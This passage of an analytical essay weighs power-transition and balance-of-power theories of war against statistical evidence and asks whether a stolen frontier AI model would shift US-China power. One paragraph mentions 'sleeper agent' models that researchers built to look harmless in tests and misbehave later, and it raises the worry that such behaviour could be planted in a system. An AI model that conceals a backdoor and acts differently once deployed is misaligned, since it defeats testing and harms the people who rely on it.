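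If the challenger already had half of the benefits, the same parity would be peaceful. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.5, even a challenger for which war is free would gain nothing by fighting, and the leader would be swapping its 0.5 for 0.4. Some other combinations show how little the point of equality matters:

| Challenger's chance of winning (p) | Challenger's share (q) | Leader's best offer | Probability of war |
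|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10% |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0% |

All of the risk appears between 0.30 and 0.35, when the challenger is still far weaker than the leader. Above 0.35, a stronger challenger gets a better offer, and the risk stays the same. With these numbers, a small leak would be as dangerous as a large one.

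Being much stronger doesn't help the leader either if its share of the benefits doesn't reflect its strength. If the challenger had half of the benefits but only a 30 per cent chance of winning, the leader would be the dissatisfied state, because it would expect 0.6 from a war but have only 0.5 without one.

### Which assumptions matter?

The figure of 25 per cent depends entirely on the costs. If the leader knew that the challenger's cost was 0.1, it would offer 0.4 and the challenger would accept, avoiding war. If war cost the leader 0.2 instead of 0.1, its best offer would be 0.5 and the risk would fall to zero. If war cost the leader nothing, it would offer 0.4 and the risk would double to 50 per cent. Powell likewise warns that the level at which risk flattens out in his example follows from the range of costs he chose.

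Balance-of-power theorists could reply that their argument depends on both the doubtfulness of victory and its cost, while the example holds the cost constant however evenly matched the two sides are. If equals fight longer and bloodier wars than unequals, as seems likely, parity might raise the leader's cost from 0.1 to 0.2 and remove the risk even though the challenger's share was still too small. But in that case the cost of war keeps the peace, and anything else that raised the cost as much would work just as well.

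Powell's central result, that the risk of war is lowest when power matches benefits, is much more robust than the percentages. It holds for any beliefs about costs, as long as neither state likes taking risks for their own sake. Powell left states that do for later work, which is a significant gap because Kim and Morrow put so much emphasis on a rising state's tolerance for risk.

Other bargaining models reach different conclusions because they describe a different kind of crisis. In a model by James Fearon, one state seizes something and the other must accept the loss or go to war. Powell reports that the risk of war in that model doesn't depend on the distribution of power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman found that dissatisfaction had no effect on the likelihood of war, but only in a version of their model where domestic politics sets each state's demands, whatever the danger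 of war. Powell's argument assumes that leaders reduce their demands when the other side gets stronger. Leaders who can't, perhaps because voters or a ruling party would punish any concession, may face a much higher risk of war than Powell's formula gives.

Both states in the example also know that p has changed. Powell uses this assumption to answer Blainey, and credits Fearon with the point. His two states agree exactly on their relative strength and still sometimes fight, so disagreement about strength can't be a necessary condition for war. It may still be a common cause, and a theft can easily produce it. A leader unaware of the leak offers nothing, and since practically every challenger now prefers war to 0.3, the risk rises from 25 per cent to nearly 100. The same happens if the stolen model is useless in war but the thief believes it has raised p to 0.5, except that the thief will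 then probably lose. Real governments can send warnings and show off weapons before they fight, so nearly 100 per cent is not a realistic estimate. But the example does suggest that the dangers Blainey and Powell describe make each other worse.

Estimating p and q for any real pair of states is much harder. Powell thinks that tests of the link between power and war should control for the existing division of benefits, and that not doing so may be one reason their results disagree. But he had no good way of measuring a state's satisfaction with what it has. He notes that, for risk-neutral states, the measure Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman proposed amounts to assuming an equal division every time. Without an independent measure, a historian can explain any war by saying that the division of benefits must not have matched the distribution of power.

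Finally, Powell assumes that a concession doesn't strengthen the state that receives it. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) examines what happens when it does, for example when new territory lets a state field a stronger army later. In the worked example, the leader offers the challenger an extra 0.15. If that came as looser export controls on AI chips, the challenger could use the chips to raise p again, and the leader would soon have to make another offer. The challenger might promise not to ask for more, but it couldn't bind itself to keep that promise once it was stronger. A leader that foresaw this would be less willing to make the first offer, even though withholding it would leave the mismatch in place.

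## What does the record of wars and capability gaps show?

Powell suspected that tests of how power relates to war disagree partly because they ignore how the states have already divided the benefits. They also disagree because researchers ask different questions. Some ask whether equally strong states get into more disputes. Others start from disputes and ask which ones become wars. A few ask whether a closing power gap is more dangerous than one that has been narrow for decades. Parity could make disputes rarer and still make each one more likely to end in war, so answering one question doesn't settle the others.

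### From steel and soldiers to a ratio

The usual unit of observation is the dyad-year, which is one pair of states in one year. France and Germany in 1905 are one case, and the same pair in 1906 is another. For each case, researchers record how strong each state was, whether a conflict began between them that year, and other facts such as whether they shared a border. They then fit a statistical model that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of conflict when the others stay the same.

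The conflict these studies measure is usually a militarized interstate dispute. Under the standard definition, which *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) quotes, a government must openly and deliberately threaten, display or use force against another state, so a threat alone counts. Disputes are uncommon even among states with plenty of opportunity for them. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (2007) used Cold War data on neighbours and on pairs that included a major power, and 892 of the 27,737 dyad-years, or 3.2 per cent, were dispute years.

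For power, most researchers use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on wars since 1816. The index averages a country's share of the world total on six indicators. *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014) gives the formula, which in words is

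CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel + energy + military spending + military personnel) ÷ 6,

where each term is the country's share of the world total. Here are two invented countries:

| Share of world total | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 8% | 18% |
| Urban population | 10% | 16% |
| Iron and steel production | 12% | 36% |
| Energy consumption | 22% | 24% |
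| Military spending | 36% | 12% |
| Military personnel | 8% | 14% |
| **CINC (average)** | **16%** | **20%** |

Country A can spend three times as much as Country B on its armed forces and still score lower on the index if B has more people and makes more steel. The index does not include software, so neither score would change if B stole A's best AI model.

Some researchers divide the weaker country's score by the stronger's, which gives 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 and puts A at the edge of Rauch's parity band. Others divide the stronger by the weaker, which gives 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25, or take the stronger country's share of the combined score, which gives 20 ÷ 36 = 0.556. On that last scale, 0.5 means equality and a figure close to 1 means overwhelming superiority.

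CINC scores look more precise than they are. Gibler (2017) ran some of the most thorough tests of parity in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, and his appendix, *Lack of change in CINC scores across time*, documents the gaps in the data. Figures for military spending are missing for 14 per cent of state-years between 1816 and 2001. Iron and steel production is zero in 56 per cent of them, mostly because many countries made none. Only 21 per cent of urban population figures have an identifiable source, and most of the rest are extrapolations or estimates.

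### Do equals get into more disputes?

Gibler's main sample has 650,557 dyad-years. In the version below, parity is the weaker state's score divided by the stronger's, so it ranges from nearly 0 to 1. Every row also controls for borders, alliances, democracy and how long the two states had been at peace.

| What else the model accounts for | Coefficient on parity | Change in the odds of a dispute, from extreme inequality to equality |
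|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.148 | +16% |
| Three outlying pairs of states | 0.023 | +2% |
| Pairs that include a small island | −0.011 | −1% |
| Region, and joining the international system in the same year | 0.113 | +12% |

None of the four coefficients is statistically distinguishable from zero, and even the largest effect is small. If the 3.2 per cent base rate from the Cold War data applied to very unequal pairs, 16 per cent higher odds would raise it to 3.7 per cent. By comparison, being neighbours multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 24 in the model behind the first row.

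The third row shows how an apparent effect of power can have another cause. A tiny island and a distant major power have almost nothing to fight about. The data contain many such pairs, which make preponderance look more peaceful than it is. Gibler's explanation is more general. States tend to enter the international system in geographic clusters, as when an empire breaks up, and neighbours then develop at a similar pace, which leaves them with similar capabilities. Of 399 pairs with a common land border, 105 had entered the system in the same year, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Neighbours also do much of the world's fighting, so parity and conflict occur together even if parity causes none of the conflict.

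A defender of Organski could answer that he expected equals to quarrel only when the challenger is dissatisfied. Gibler tested this too, treating a state as satisfied if its alliances resembled those of the leading power (Britain until 1945, the United States afterwards). In one of his models, the odds of a dispute were about twice as high at total preponderance as at equality for a pair whose less satisfied member scored 0 on this measure, which runs from −1 to 1. That's the reverse of Organski's prediction, though the uncertainty is wide and Gibler calls the overall effect minimal. Alliances are also a poor guide to contentment, since a country can stay out of Washington's alliances without wanting to overturn the existing order.

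Researchers can get a significant result for either balance-of-power theory or power transition theory by changing how they set up the data. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, does this on purpose. Its first test covers 1816 to 2014 and measures which of two countries starts a confrontation. The stronger one does so more often, which the chapter presents as support for balance-of-power theory. The second test measures only whether a confrontation began, regardless of who started it. Unequal pairs fight less, which the chapter presents as support for power transition theory. The chapter does not explain the contradiction.

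The two results may not contradict each other. By the first test's estimate, a country ten times as strong as its opponent has about 21 per cent higher odds of starting a confrontation than it would against an equal, while the weaker country's odds are about 18 per cent lower. These changes almost cancel out, so the test gives some evidence about which side starts confrontations but very little about how often they occur. Organski could be right that equals clash more often and wrong that the weaker side usually attacks. Either way the effects are tiny, and the chapter describes the change in predicted probability as negligible.

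Distance might explain why the effects look so weak. A country loses strength as it projects force farther from home, which the economist Kenneth Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose the leader has 100 units of power, the challenger has 70, and the leader loses a third of its strength crossing an ocean. The leader is clearly stronger in mid-ocean but slightly weaker on the challenger's coast. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that studies miss the real relationship if they leave out this gradient, and reports that there is still no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger disputes. Correcting for distance is sensible, particularly for the United States and China, but Gibler had already tried two standard adjustments for it. In his models, the effect of parity still disappeared once he accounted for the outlying pairs, the small islands,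 or region and date of entry.

### Does parity turn disputes into wars?

Most disputes stop well short of war, so parity could matter more for wars than these results suggest. In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) studied the outbreak of war among all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. When he examined seven suspected causes one at a time, war was generally more likely between states of roughly equal power, as expected. When he considered them together, the factor most strongly associated with war was a shared border, followed in order by the absence of an alliance, an advanced economy, a democracy and overwhelming preponderance, and then by the presence of a major power.

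Relative power ranked fifth of Bremer's six factors, a modest result for a factor with two grand theories built on it. The finding also concerns *overwhelming* preponderance. A pair of states with a two-to-one power ratio has neither parity nor overwhelming preponderance, so the finding doesn't imply that moving from that ratio to equality makes war more likely. Later researchers worried about the method as well. Two states at peace last year will probably be at peace this year whatever their strength, so successive years of the same pair carry less information than the sample size suggests. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (Buhaug 2005) started from Bremer's article and addressed this problem, and noted that no study of this type could by then get published without correcting for it.

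Most of the interstate wars listed in Gibler's appendix were fought between unequal sides. The appendix gives the stronger side's share of the two sides' combined capability, measured by CINC, for 94 entries (one war appears twice). The stronger side had an advantage of three to one or more in 60 of them. The weaker side had at least 80 per cent of the stronger side's capability in only nine.

That isn't yet evidence against parity, because most pairs of states are unequal too. The stronger state's share averages 0.86 across all pairs and 0.79 across the wars, so the warring sides were somewhat more equal than usual. But among pairs with a common land border, the average is 0.80. Wars are about as lopsided as neighbours are, which is roughly what one would expect if borders explained who fights and parity added nothing. (The comparison is rough. The list combines allies into sides, and some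 of the wars were far from home for one of them.)

Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, reaches the opposite conclusion for great powers, the states that matter most here. He claims very strong evidence that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers that already had a dispute. He thought earlier tests were flawed because they covered only pairs of states, left out geography and alliances, and mixed balances of power with nuclear "balances of terror". His result is probably the best statistical evidence that parity encourages war. Organski's theory was always about great powers, and there is no reason to expect a border war in Central America to follow the same logic.

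But looking only at states already in a dispute creates selection bias. Imagine 100 pairs of equal states and 100 unequal pairs. Among the equal pairs, fear of a terrible war prevents all but ten disputes, but those ten are over things both sides care about intensely, and five become wars. The unequal pairs have 40 disputes, and the weaker side backs down in most of them, but ten become wars. In this example, disputes between equals are twice as likely to become wars, even though the equal pairs fight half as many wars overall.

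| | Disputes | Wars | Wars per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal pairs | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 unequal pairs | 40 | 10 | 25% |

A study of disputes would find that parity doubles the risk of war, while a study of all pairs of states would find that it halves the risk. Balance-of-power theorists can therefore accept Moul's finding and keep their theory. Bremer's result counts against this defense because he studied all pairs and found overwhelming preponderance safer, but his result is weak and covers mostly minor powers.

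Too few great powers have fought each other for any method to settle whether parity or preponderance makes war more likely. Researchers can add minor powers, which makes the sample larger but less relevant, or study only great powers and get a result that depends on a handful of cases. Koch's *Testing the Power Transition Theory with Relative Military Power* (2021) found support for the theory in three pairs of states and rightly called for a larger sample.

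Size also complicates comparisons between great powers and other countries. *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) argues that preponderance may pacify, but that larger and more powerful countries have both better means and stronger incentives to fight. A great power's equal must also be a great power, so parity at the top always involves two large militaries. A model that doesn't separate size from balance will therefore attribute the effect of size to parity.

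### How good is the ruler?

The discussion so far has assumed that the standard capability ratio is a sound measure of power. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested whether it could predict who would come out ahead in a dispute, and it did barely better than random guessing. If the ratio can't predict who will prevail, it's hard to see how it could show when both sides have reason to doubt the outcome.

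They then used machine learning to build a better measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same underlying data. They estimated from past disputes how soldiers, steel and the other components combine, rather than weighting them equally. The new score was an order of magnitude better at predicting outcomes. Replacing the old ratio with it in 18 earlier studies usually improved the fit.

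*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), however, finds that relative military capability is the most powerful and consistent predictor of victory in interstate wars, ahead of wealth and democracy. The two findings can both hold because many disputes end when one government cares less about the issue, or when both lose interest, which has nothing to do with steel production. Wars last long enough for material strength to affect the outcome.

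Random errors in a measure of power usually make its estimated effect look smaller than it is, so some of Gibler's null results may be due to bad data, not to parity having no effect on war. But some of CINC's errors are systematic. It weights population heavily, so it gave China 17 per cent of the world's capabilities in 1860, the year British and French troops occupied Beijing. Errors like this could bias a result in either direction.

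Scholars have tried other measures, including gross domestic product and surplus domestic product, which subtracts what a country needs to keep its people alive. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, all of these measures correlate strongly with one another, so switching between them rarely changes much. The correlation is less reassuring for the few cases that matter to the theory, because two measures can both rank the United States above Belgium but give different results on whether China is at parity with the United States.

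### Is it the gap or the change in the gap?

Both theories are about states whose power is changing, but most of the tests compare levels of power. In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), Lemke and Werner looked for extraordinary military buildups as a sign of the challenger's intentions. They argued that war should be most likely when the challenger has reached parity and is building up its forces faster than the dominant state. They also replaced the single world hierarchy with a set of local ones, so that the theory could apply to minor powers competing within their own region. They found strong support among both the major and minor powers they examined.

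A military buildup is visible before a war, so using it to measure dissatisfaction avoids the circular reasoning of calling a state dissatisfied because it fought. But a government that has already decided on war, or expects to be attacked, will arm, so the buildup may be a step toward a war that had some other cause. It would still be a valuable warning sign, but it is weaker evidence that parity and dissatisfaction cause wars than the statistics suggest.

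Gibler also examined change more directly, by measuring how far each pair of states had moved from its starting point. Pairs that had moved towards parity had more disputes. If the stronger state's share fell by 0.1, say from 0.7 to 0.6, the odds of a dispute rose by about 13 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Once he accounted for whether the two states were rivals, the increase shrank to about 4 per cent and was no longer significant. Gibler concludes that hostility drives the move towards parity. Rivals race to match each other's armies, so the same quarrel produces both the convergence and the disputes.

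A good objection is that catching up may be part of what turns two countries into rivals. If so, controlling for rivalry removes some of the effect being measured. Britain and Germany before 1914 are a likely example. The statistics don't show whether the rivalry or the catching up came first, and the order probably varies from pair to pair.

Studies that take account of benefits do better. *Power, territory, and interstate conflict* looks at disputed territory, where it is clear who holds what, and finds that when the weaker state controls the territory, growth in the stronger state's power makes conflict more likely. Carroll and Kenkel also used their new score to repeat a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues on power and benefits. Contrary to the original conclusions, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. This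 is close to what Powell's model predicts, and it counts against the view that parity is the moment of greatest danger.

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, argue that power transitions are remarkably rare, have mostly been peaceful and seldom come from differences in economic growth. Wars between rising and dominant powers are also infrequent. In their account, wars usually cause transitions by wrecking one of the great powers, rather than resulting from them as Organski held. They add that no state has ever dominated the European or international system long enough to arrange it to suit itself, which would mean a challenger has no leader's order to resent.

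Power transition theorists can fairly answer part of this criticism, because their theory only needs war to be more likely during a transition than at other times. Transitions don't have to be common or always violent. The objection that war comes before the transition is harder to answer. If war causes the transition, researchers who count wars near transitions will find many and mistake the effect for the cause.

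Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, also used his own data on wars since 1648 to study why states fought. He found that rising, great and dominant powers went to war for standing far more often than for security or material gain, and concluded that neither power transition theory nor balance-of-power theory has any support. That seems too harsh on Organski, because a latecomer that has grown strong and wants the status to match is dissatisfied in exactly the sense he meant, even if it cares nothing for territory.

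### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The best-known figure in this debate comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, who looked for cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. He counted sixteen, of which twelve ended in war. He calls the danger the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison thinks the record makes war between the United States and China much more likely than most people suppose, though not inevitable.

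In Allison's list, twelve of sixteen rivalries ended in war, a rate of 75 per cent. Even a random sample this small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent. Allison chose his cases rather than sampling them at random, and a rivalry that led to a great war is much easier to notice than one that faded away. If he missed four peaceful cases, the rate would fall to 60 per cent. He also has no comparison group. Great powers fought each other often between 1500 and 1815, whether or not one of them was rising, so a high rate of war among rising powers might only reflect a violent period.

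Six of his twelve cases fall within the period CINC covers, counting Japan's wars against China and Russia as one case and the Second World War as two. Readers can use Gibler's list to check how equal the two sides were. The figures show the weaker side's capability as a percentage of the stronger side's.

| War | By CINC | By military spending |
|---|---|---|
| Franco-Prussian War | 90 | 77 |
| Second World War | 51 | 86 |
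| Russo-Japanese War | 48 | 75 |
| First World War | 37 | 60 |
| Crimean War | 26 | 18 |
| First Sino-Japanese War | 18 | 0 |

Only the Franco-Prussian War falls within Rauch's parity band when power is measured by CINC, and only the Second World War does when it is measured by military spending. The spending figure of zero almost certainly reflects missing Chinese or Japanese data. The list dates the world wars to 1917 and 1941, when the United States joined, so the figures for those wars describe enlarged coalitions rather than the balance leaders had in mind at the outset. Even so, the figures make it hard to use Allison's cases as evidence about parity. In each case a rising power alarmed others, often well before or well after it reached parity with any of them.

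In Washington Monthly (2016), Lebow and the classicist Daniel Tompkins dispute even that much. They argue that dominant powers have invariably tried to bring rising powers into international society rather than isolate or attack them, and that the rising powers were eager to join. Sweden, Prussia, Russia, Japan and the United States all wanted great-power status, and attacking the strongest great power would have been a poor way to gain it.

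"Invariably" is too strong, since American export controls on AI chips, for example, are hardly an attempt to integrate China. But the criticism does show that the findings depend heavily on the choice of cases. Lebow and Valentino count actual transitions and find mostly peace, while Allison counts threatened ones and finds mostly war. A state that feels threatened enough to appear on Allison's list is already in an unusually tense relationship, so his 75 per cent rate of war partly reflects that tension rather than the effect of rising power.

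### Can these averages say anything about two nuclear powers?

Rough equality in capability hasn't been followed by war in most cases, and its average effect on disputes is too small and too fragile for a government to base its policy on. Whether two states are neighbours or rivals has mattered much more. The United States and China don't share a border, which is reassuring, but they are rivals. In Gibler's data, rivalry multiplies the odds of a dispute by about seven.

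The averages are much less informative about whether a dispute between nuclear powers would turn into a war, because the relevant history covers very few pairs of countries. The United States and Russia, including the Soviet period, had at least fourteen disputes while the weaker country's CINC score was between 80 and 86 per cent of the stronger's, and none led to a war between them. Parity may have made those disputes more common while nuclear weapons stopped them from escalating, or both countries may have had other reasons for restraint.

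Crisher (2014) argues in *Inequality Amid Equality* that balanced pairs differ a great deal from one another, and that the likelihood of conflict within them depends on how uncertain the states are about the losses it would bring. This is one reason not to apply an average for all balanced pairs to this one. Two equals with conventional armies can each imagine a short war with few losses, but it is much harder to expect that of a nuclear exchange.

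A long peace is also weaker evidence of a low risk of war than it looks. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949 and came to an end 42 years later, in 1991. If the risk of war had been 7 per cent every year, the chance of getting through all 42 years without one would have been about 5 per cent. The absence of war alone therefore doesn't rule out a yearly risk close to 7 per cent, which would add up to about an even chance of war over a decade.

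The data contain very few shifts in capability like the one a theft would cause. Gibler found that national capabilities are largely static, and the shifts in the other studies came mostly from growth, arms races and defeat in war. None of these datasets records whether one great power secretly acquired another's best technology, and the averages would look the same whether such a shift was harmless or extremely dangerous.

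## Does a stolen model raise national power or only one part of it?

Power transition theory and balance-of-power theory both base their predictions on a state's overall strength, and an AI model is only one part of that strength. How much a stolen model adds to national power depends on what else the thief needs to make it useful and how long the copy stays close to the best models.

Some writers treat the model as nearly all of national power. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, warns that China might be the first to develop advanced artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), possibly through espionage. Beijing would then have military and economic superiority and, he writes, "a strategic monopoly on global power". He calls this a very real possibility but doesn't explain how having the model would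 lead to dominating the world, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

### What does the thief get?

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, lists the likely benefits to China of a stolen model. Chinese hackers could use it to write malware that evades detection or to find software flaws unknown to the developers. China's armed forces already use American models with published weights, and could use a stolen one too. Chinese laboratories could use it to assist their research, produce training data for their next model, or distil it into smaller, cheaper models that undercut American companies. The piece doesn't measure any of these gains, but all are plausible.

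The thief can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the thief's own data, perhaps a military archive. Its engineers can also examine the model's inner workings, which the developer's ordinary customers can't do.

Stolen weights don't come with the chips and electricity needed to run them. They also don't reveal which data the developer chose, which experiments failed, or how its engineers kept thousands of chips working together for months. A laboratory without that knowledge can adapt the copy but may struggle to train its successor. The rival also has to fit the model into ministries, factories and military units whose staff have always worked without it.

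A shortage of chips limits some uses of a model much more than others. Suppose the leader's data centres can run ten million copies of the model at once and the thief's can run one million (both numbers are invented). Both countries can easily supply a hacking unit that needs a thousand copies. But if each country wants to give 100 million office workers an assistant, the leader can serve one in ten of them at any moment and the thief only one in a hundred. So a theft helps most with work that a small team can do in secret, and least with the broad economic growth on which Organski's theory depends. Distillation reduces this handicap because a smaller model needs fewer chips, but the smaller model is usually less capable.

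The thief must also decide whether it can trust the copy. The Cipher Brief describes "sleeper agent" models, which researchers built to appear harmless in tests and misbehave later, and warns that China could plant such behaviour in American systems. A Chinese general would have the same worry about a model stolen from an American company. He might reasonably want months of testing before using it in a weapon, and by then a better model would probably exist.

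### Would any measure of power register the theft?

Scholars' measures of the present balance of power disagree so much that the effect of one stolen model would be hard to detect. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) compared China with the great powers of 1820 to 1990. The figures below are percentages of the leading state's total, so China's are percentages of the American total.

| Measure | China | Median great power, 1820–1990 |
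|---|---|---|
| GDP, adjusted for local prices | 130 | 27 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 36 | 15 |
| Military spending | 32 | 48 |
| Military personnel | 153 | 175 |

The 130 per cent figure adjusts for lower prices in China. At market exchange rates, China's economy is still the second largest. The adjustment makes sense for soldiers' pay, but it exaggerates how many foreign chips China can afford, because chip sellers want dollars.

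In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley recommends the measure in the second row because total output ignores a country's costs. A huge population produces a great deal but also consumes most of it. Beckley wants to count net resources, which are what a country has left after feeding, policing and protecting its people, and he approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. If two countries each produce $10 trillion a year, but the first has a billion people and the second has 100 million, the second is ten times as powerful by Beckley's measure.

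Rauch's parity band runs from 80 to 120 per cent of the other country's power. Compared with the United States, China is already above that band by total GDP, but below 40 per cent by Beckley's measure. Any judgement about parity therefore depends on which measure is used, and that choice changes China's relative position much more than a theft would.

Lind accepts Beckley's measure as a rough guide but objects to judging power by income per head alone. Soviet GDP per head never exceeded 37 per cent of the leader's, yet early in the Cold War the Soviet Union led the world in chemistry, mathematics and physics and built world-class space and nuclear technology. Its leaders funded this by depriving their people of consumer goods. In Lind's view, an income gap doesn't decide a contest if the poorer country can produce the leading technologies. A country that steals an AI model has one of those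 technologies but hasn't shown that it can produce it.

Lind's historical figures also make it doubtful that a challenger must be near parity to be dangerous. The typical great power had about a quarter of the leader's GDP but still competed with it, and the Soviet Union sustained the Cold War for decades with at most about 44 per cent. China clearly has the means to do the same, so it wouldn't need a stolen model to become a serious rival. But Lind's thresholds only show which states could compete, not when competition turned into war, so Organski could still be right about the timing of wars.

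A theft would change Beckley's measure more than GDP, because output enters the measure twice. If a stolen model raised China's output by 1 per cent and left America's unchanged, China would rise from 130 to 131.3 per cent of America's level by GDP and from 36 to 36.7 per cent by Beckley's measure. To reach 80 per cent by Beckley's measure, China's output would have to grow by 49 per cent relative to America's. If China grew at 5 per cent a year and the United States at 2, with both populations constant, that would take almost 14 years.

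Either measure would respond late, because companies have to put the model to work before it raises output. National accounts record spending on AI much sooner than they record the benefits of using it. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington research institute, the American economy grew by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025, excluding information-processing equipment and software. A state that cancelled an expensive training run because it had stolen a better model might even record slightly lower GDP that year.

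Compute share, a country's share of the world's AI computing power, wouldn't register the theft at all, since copying a file creates no chips. The four possible measures compare like this:

| Measure | What a theft changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of the best model a country can run | The thief matches the leader | As soon as the copy runs, though only the thief may know |
| Compute share | Nothing | Only if the thief later gets more chips |
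| GDP | Output of organisations that use the model | After they adopt it, probably over years |
| GDP × GDP per head | The same, about twice as strongly | With the same delay |

Compute share helps show how much a thief could do with a stolen model, and related figures favour the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that American cloud companies will spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, double what they spent in 2024. CSIS reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, and that the United States also leads in semiconductors. Cloud market share is only a rough measure of AI computing capacity, because cloud companies also host ordinary websites and databases, and the figure leaves out firms that build data centres for themselves.

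China's advantage is in electricity. In 2023 it generated 31.7 per cent of the world's supply, more than twice as much as the United States. So a Chinese agency with a stolen model would probably have less trouble powering data centres than filling them with good chips, and the model's weights wouldn't help it get those chips.

Analysts disagree about how much this shortage holds China back. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) argues that the gap in models shrank to two or three months while Washington was tightening its export controls, and Lind also thinks China is adapting to the controls successfully. Private tests suggest a much longer lag. Even if the two-to-three-month estimate were right, it would show only that China can build good models with the chips it has, and running those models for a whole economy takes many more chips.

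### How quickly does a stolen copy go out of date?

One way to rate an AI model is by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose that the best model can complete 16-hour tasks, and that this length doubles every four months. After t months, the leader's newest model can complete tasks of

16 × 2^(t/4) hours.

After a year, that is 128 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. A thief that can't improve its copy still has a 16-hour model, so it is behind by a factor of eight after one year and 64 after two.

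In practice the thief's engineers will probably make some progress. If the task length of their best version doubles every d months, the leader's advantage after t months is

2^(t/4 − t/d).

The lag in the last column below is the time since the leader had a model as good as the thief's, which equals t × (1 − 4/d) months.

| Thief's doubling time | Leader's advantage after a year | Thief's lag after a year |
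|---|---|---|
| Never improves | 8-fold | 12 months |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 8 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2-fold | 4 months |
| 4 months | None | None |
| 3 months | The thief is 2-fold ahead | The thief is ahead |

A thief that progresses two-thirds as fast as the leader is only four months behind after a year, which would still be an improvement for Chinese laboratories. The table can't show whether the thief could build on a model it didn't train. If its engineers can only run the copy, the first row applies, however talented they are.

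How long the copy stays useful also depends on how fast the thief improves its own models. If those models start seven months behind a leader that doubles every four months, they need 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 doublings to match the copy. That takes seven months at the leader's pace, 14 months if they double every eight months, and 21 if they double every twelve. A frozen copy therefore stays useful longest to the country that improves its own models most slowly. This creates a trade-off for Washington, because export controls that slow Chinese laboratories also make stealing from American ones more worthwhile.

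The stolen copy falls behind newer models but keeps the abilities it had when it was taken. A model that could break into a power company's network on the day of the theft can still do so a year later if nobody has fixed the flaws it used. The leader can use its newer models to look for those flaws first, and its head start in finding them grows with every release. But network owners have to install the repairs, and many organisations run old software for years. For hacking, the useful life of a stolen model may depend more on how quickly the victim's country repairs its systems than on how quickly its laboratories improve their models.

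Task length is also a poor measure of national power. A model that handles tasks eight times as long doesn't make a country's army eight times as good, and the country might gain very little if its army hardly uses AI.

### Does adoption matter more than invention?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that power shifts towards the country that spreads a general-purpose technology (one with uses almost everywhere) through its economy fastest, wherever it was invented. He disagrees with the many accounts that focus on which country led the newest industries, such as textiles in the first industrial revolution or electricity and chemicals in the second. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that technologies have an impact only when they reach their potential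 users, who in the case of electricity were in nearly every sector.

If Ding is right, a state that steals a model gains the invention, which matters less to national power than adoption. It must still do the slow work of adopting the model, and its rival may be better prepared for that.

Ding applied the argument to AI in May 2026, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He was answering an Anthropic policy paper that claimed a government could field a new model's military capabilities in "weeks, not years". Ding replies that he found slow adoption in more than ten general-purpose technologies. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through weapons. He adds that China is bad at adopting such technologies. For example, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate,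 even though China has strong cloud companies such as Alibaba.

Anthropic's example was the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing new equipment has shrunk to weeks. Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in the drones used there. The two claims are compatible. A drone unit can install new software in weeks, while an army may need decades to reorganise its supply system around a technology. Quick software updates could help a state that has stolen a model carry out a surprise attack. But the theft does little to help with the slower reorganisation, which should matter more to a government that expects a long war.

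The surveys that CSIS collected don't settle which country is ahead in adoption:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

McKinsey's figures are for Greater China and North America. Microsoft's percentages imply that about 150 million Chinese use AI, compared with 58 million Americans. Economic growth per head depends on the percentage of people who use AI, but a country with more users also collects more data from them. None of the surveys shows how much work AI does for its users. An organisation counts as a user whether it has used AI to rebuild its production lines or only to draft an occasional email.

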